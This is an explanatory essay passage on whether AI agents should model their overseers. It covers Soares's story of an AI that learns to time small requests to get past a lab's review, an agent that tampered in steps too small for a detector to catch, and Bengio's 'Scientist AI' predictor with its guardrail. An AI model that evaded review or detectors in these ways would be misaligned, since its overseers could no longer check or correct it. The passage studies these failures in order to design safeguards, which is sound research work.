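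In principle, overseers could use the theorem's extraction method to measure how well an agent predicts them without looking inside it, because the method needs only the agent's choices. So far, Richens and colleagues have demonstrated it only in their small random environment. The method can also show only that the agent's behaviour contains information about its overseers, not that the agent uses that information to plan.

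### Relying on ignorance

Where people aren't part of the task, designers may be able to keep an agent ignorant of its overseer for a while. Taylor and colleagues call it "unsatisfactory in the long term" to rely on a system not knowing a fact it could discover, because they want methods that keep working as systems become more capable. Otherwise, the gap between what developers can do safely and what they can do efficiently will keep growing, and so will the temptation to drop the safeguard. An overseer is certainly discoverable, since the wording of a task, a delay before a reply or a gap in the training data could each reveal one.

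The best reply is that some safeguards don't have to last. If an AI designs a transit system and people then audit the plans, the audit depends on what the AI knew when it drew them up, because nothing it learns later can change them. This works for a system that delivers a finished product and stops, but not for an agent that stays in contact with people and keeps learning from them.

An agent that knows only some things about its overseer can also form a wrong model of it instead of none, as happened with the OpenAI agents that tried to fool a check that didn't exist.

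Another approach is to let the agent learn about people but train it to drop any line of thought that leads towards deceiving them. Soares (2023) argues in *Deep Deceptiveness* that the underlying problem remains, because if deceiving the operators would help the agent reach its goal, an agent that is good at exploiting useful facts will tend to find a way to exploit the fact that deception helps.

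Soares tells a deliberately fanciful story about an AI that sends lists of experiments to a biology laboratory. The AI notices that long lists cause delays. The delays occur because the operators read long lists before releasing them. They reject many of them, but the AI doesn't remember the rejected lists and can't think about the review. It extrapolates from the delays it remembers and calculates that a very long list could tie up the laboratory for 200 years.

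Whenever the AI studies what triggers the delays, its thoughts break off. It treats this as an ordinary obstacle and tries a trick that has worked elsewhere. It translates the problem into an abstract network, searches for a solution there, and finds that it should wait for a particular weekday and send a dozen small requests first. In the real world, this is a plan for getting past the operators' review, but no step towards it looked deceptive. The developers can't train the trick away without making the AI much less capable, because the same trick helps it play strategy games and route network traffic.

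Commenting on a draft, Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center wondered why an AI would take such an elaborate detour before trying something more mundane. He also pointed out that most people who want non-deceptive AI hope to train it to report its own reasoning faithfully, which goes further than penalising deception. Soares expects a similar failure there, because an AI can fully understand its own reasoning without caring about reporting it.

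The story isn't evidence that any of this will happen. In the closest experimental result, from Uesato and colleagues, an agent learned to tamper in steps too small for a detector to pick up. But that agent had no suppressed thoughts to work around, and training simply reinforced whatever the detector missed.

Soares accepts that developers could avoid deception in two ways. They could understand the AI's thinking well enough to stop it from ever assembling a deceptive plan, or they could arrange matters so that deception doesn't help it. The second is the better reply to the argument, and it would work in the story. Timing the requests helps the AI only because the operators' scrutiny varies with the length of a list, its novelty and the day. If they reviewed a fixed share of lists chosen at random, the AI would gain nothing by waiting for a particular weekday, however well it understood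 the review. It could still gain by writing lists that look harmless to a reviewer, so the operators would need other measures to prevent that.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The most ambitious attempt to remove what an AI gains from modeling its overseer is to build an AI with knowledge but no goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed such a system, a "Scientist AI" that builds theories to explain data and uses them to estimate the probability of answers to questions. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe agency as resting on affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. Their design pursues intelligence while limiting affordances and goal-directedness.

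The 2025 proposal described a system without situational awareness, which made it sound partly like a behaviorist design. The latest version, set out in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), doesn't depend on ignorance. Its predictor is meant to model people's plans and deceptions, and even to forecast the effects of its own answers. The paper calls the predictor disinterested because its training gives it no stake in those effects.

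Two features of the training are meant to achieve this. First, the data distinguishes "someone wrote that X" from "X is true", so the predictor learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. It learns to use a text in which someone begs not to die as evidence about the writer, not as an example of how to talk. Second, the training objective depends only on a fixed dataset, so developers can't reward a predictor for what happens after they release its answers, or choose between saved copies on that basis. If they record what happens, they can use it only as data for a later training run.

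Separate code, which people can inspect, decides how to use the predictions. If several forecasts of a bank run would be self-fulfilling, this code picks one by an explicit rule, such as preferring the least harmful. A guardrail also withholds any answer that the predictor expects to multiply the odds of a specified harm (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) by some factor or more, compared with staying silent. If the factor is 2 and the harm has a 1% chance when the system stays silent, the guardrail blocks any answer expected to raise that chance to about 2% or more.

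Small risks can still get through. An answer that adds 0.05 to the log-odds of harm is well below the threshold, but if the effects of 100 such answers add up, the chance of harm rises from 1% to 60%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. For their argument to hold, they must also assume that the total risk remains acceptable when an ideal predictor runs behind the guardrail.

Their main theorem puts an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, one that would raise the risk of the specified harm too far despite the guardrail. They group all possible predictors by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and *C* the largest factor by which training can increase a group's share. The chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is then at most *C* × *R*. If *R* were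 one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

The proof takes a few lines of algebra, so the conclusion depends on *C* and *R*, which nobody can compute in practice. Bengio and colleagues argue that *C* should be small because nothing in training points towards the dangerous predictors, and that *R* should be tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In one example, a predictor screens the replies of a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users takes 100 misjudged replies per user. If the misjudgements were independent and each had a 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

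They present that number only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Still, the number makes the case look stronger than it is, because a single flaw can cause all 10,000 errors. For example, a predictor that misunderstood how flattery affects vulnerable people might misjudge every reply for the same reason. If one possible predictor in a million had such a flaw and was dangerous because of it, *R* would be at least one in a million. Training should work against the flaw, since the design requires questions about harm to have significant weight in the objective, but experiments have to establish how well it would do so.

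The design is also unfinished. Bengio and colleagues say what the data labelling must achieve but give no algorithm for it. They concede that the predictor could hold knowledge it can't put into words, so they haven't fully solved the problem of the guarded vault. Following their rule against selecting predictors by results would take discipline. A company would break it by replacing a predictor because customers disliked what followed from its answers. According to Be Giant's November 2026 magazine article *How to keep AI in check*, researchers in Montreal are still building the system, mainly as a guardrail for other AI.

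The safety argument covers only the predictor, but much of the demand is for agents. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from the nonprofit Bengio founded to develop the design, describes agentic extensions as current research. An agent built on an honest predictor would have an excellent model of its overseer. If its code chose the ledger report with the best predicted net result, it would choose the steering report, even though the prediction was honest. The guardrail would stop it only if the designers had counted a misled overseer as a harm.
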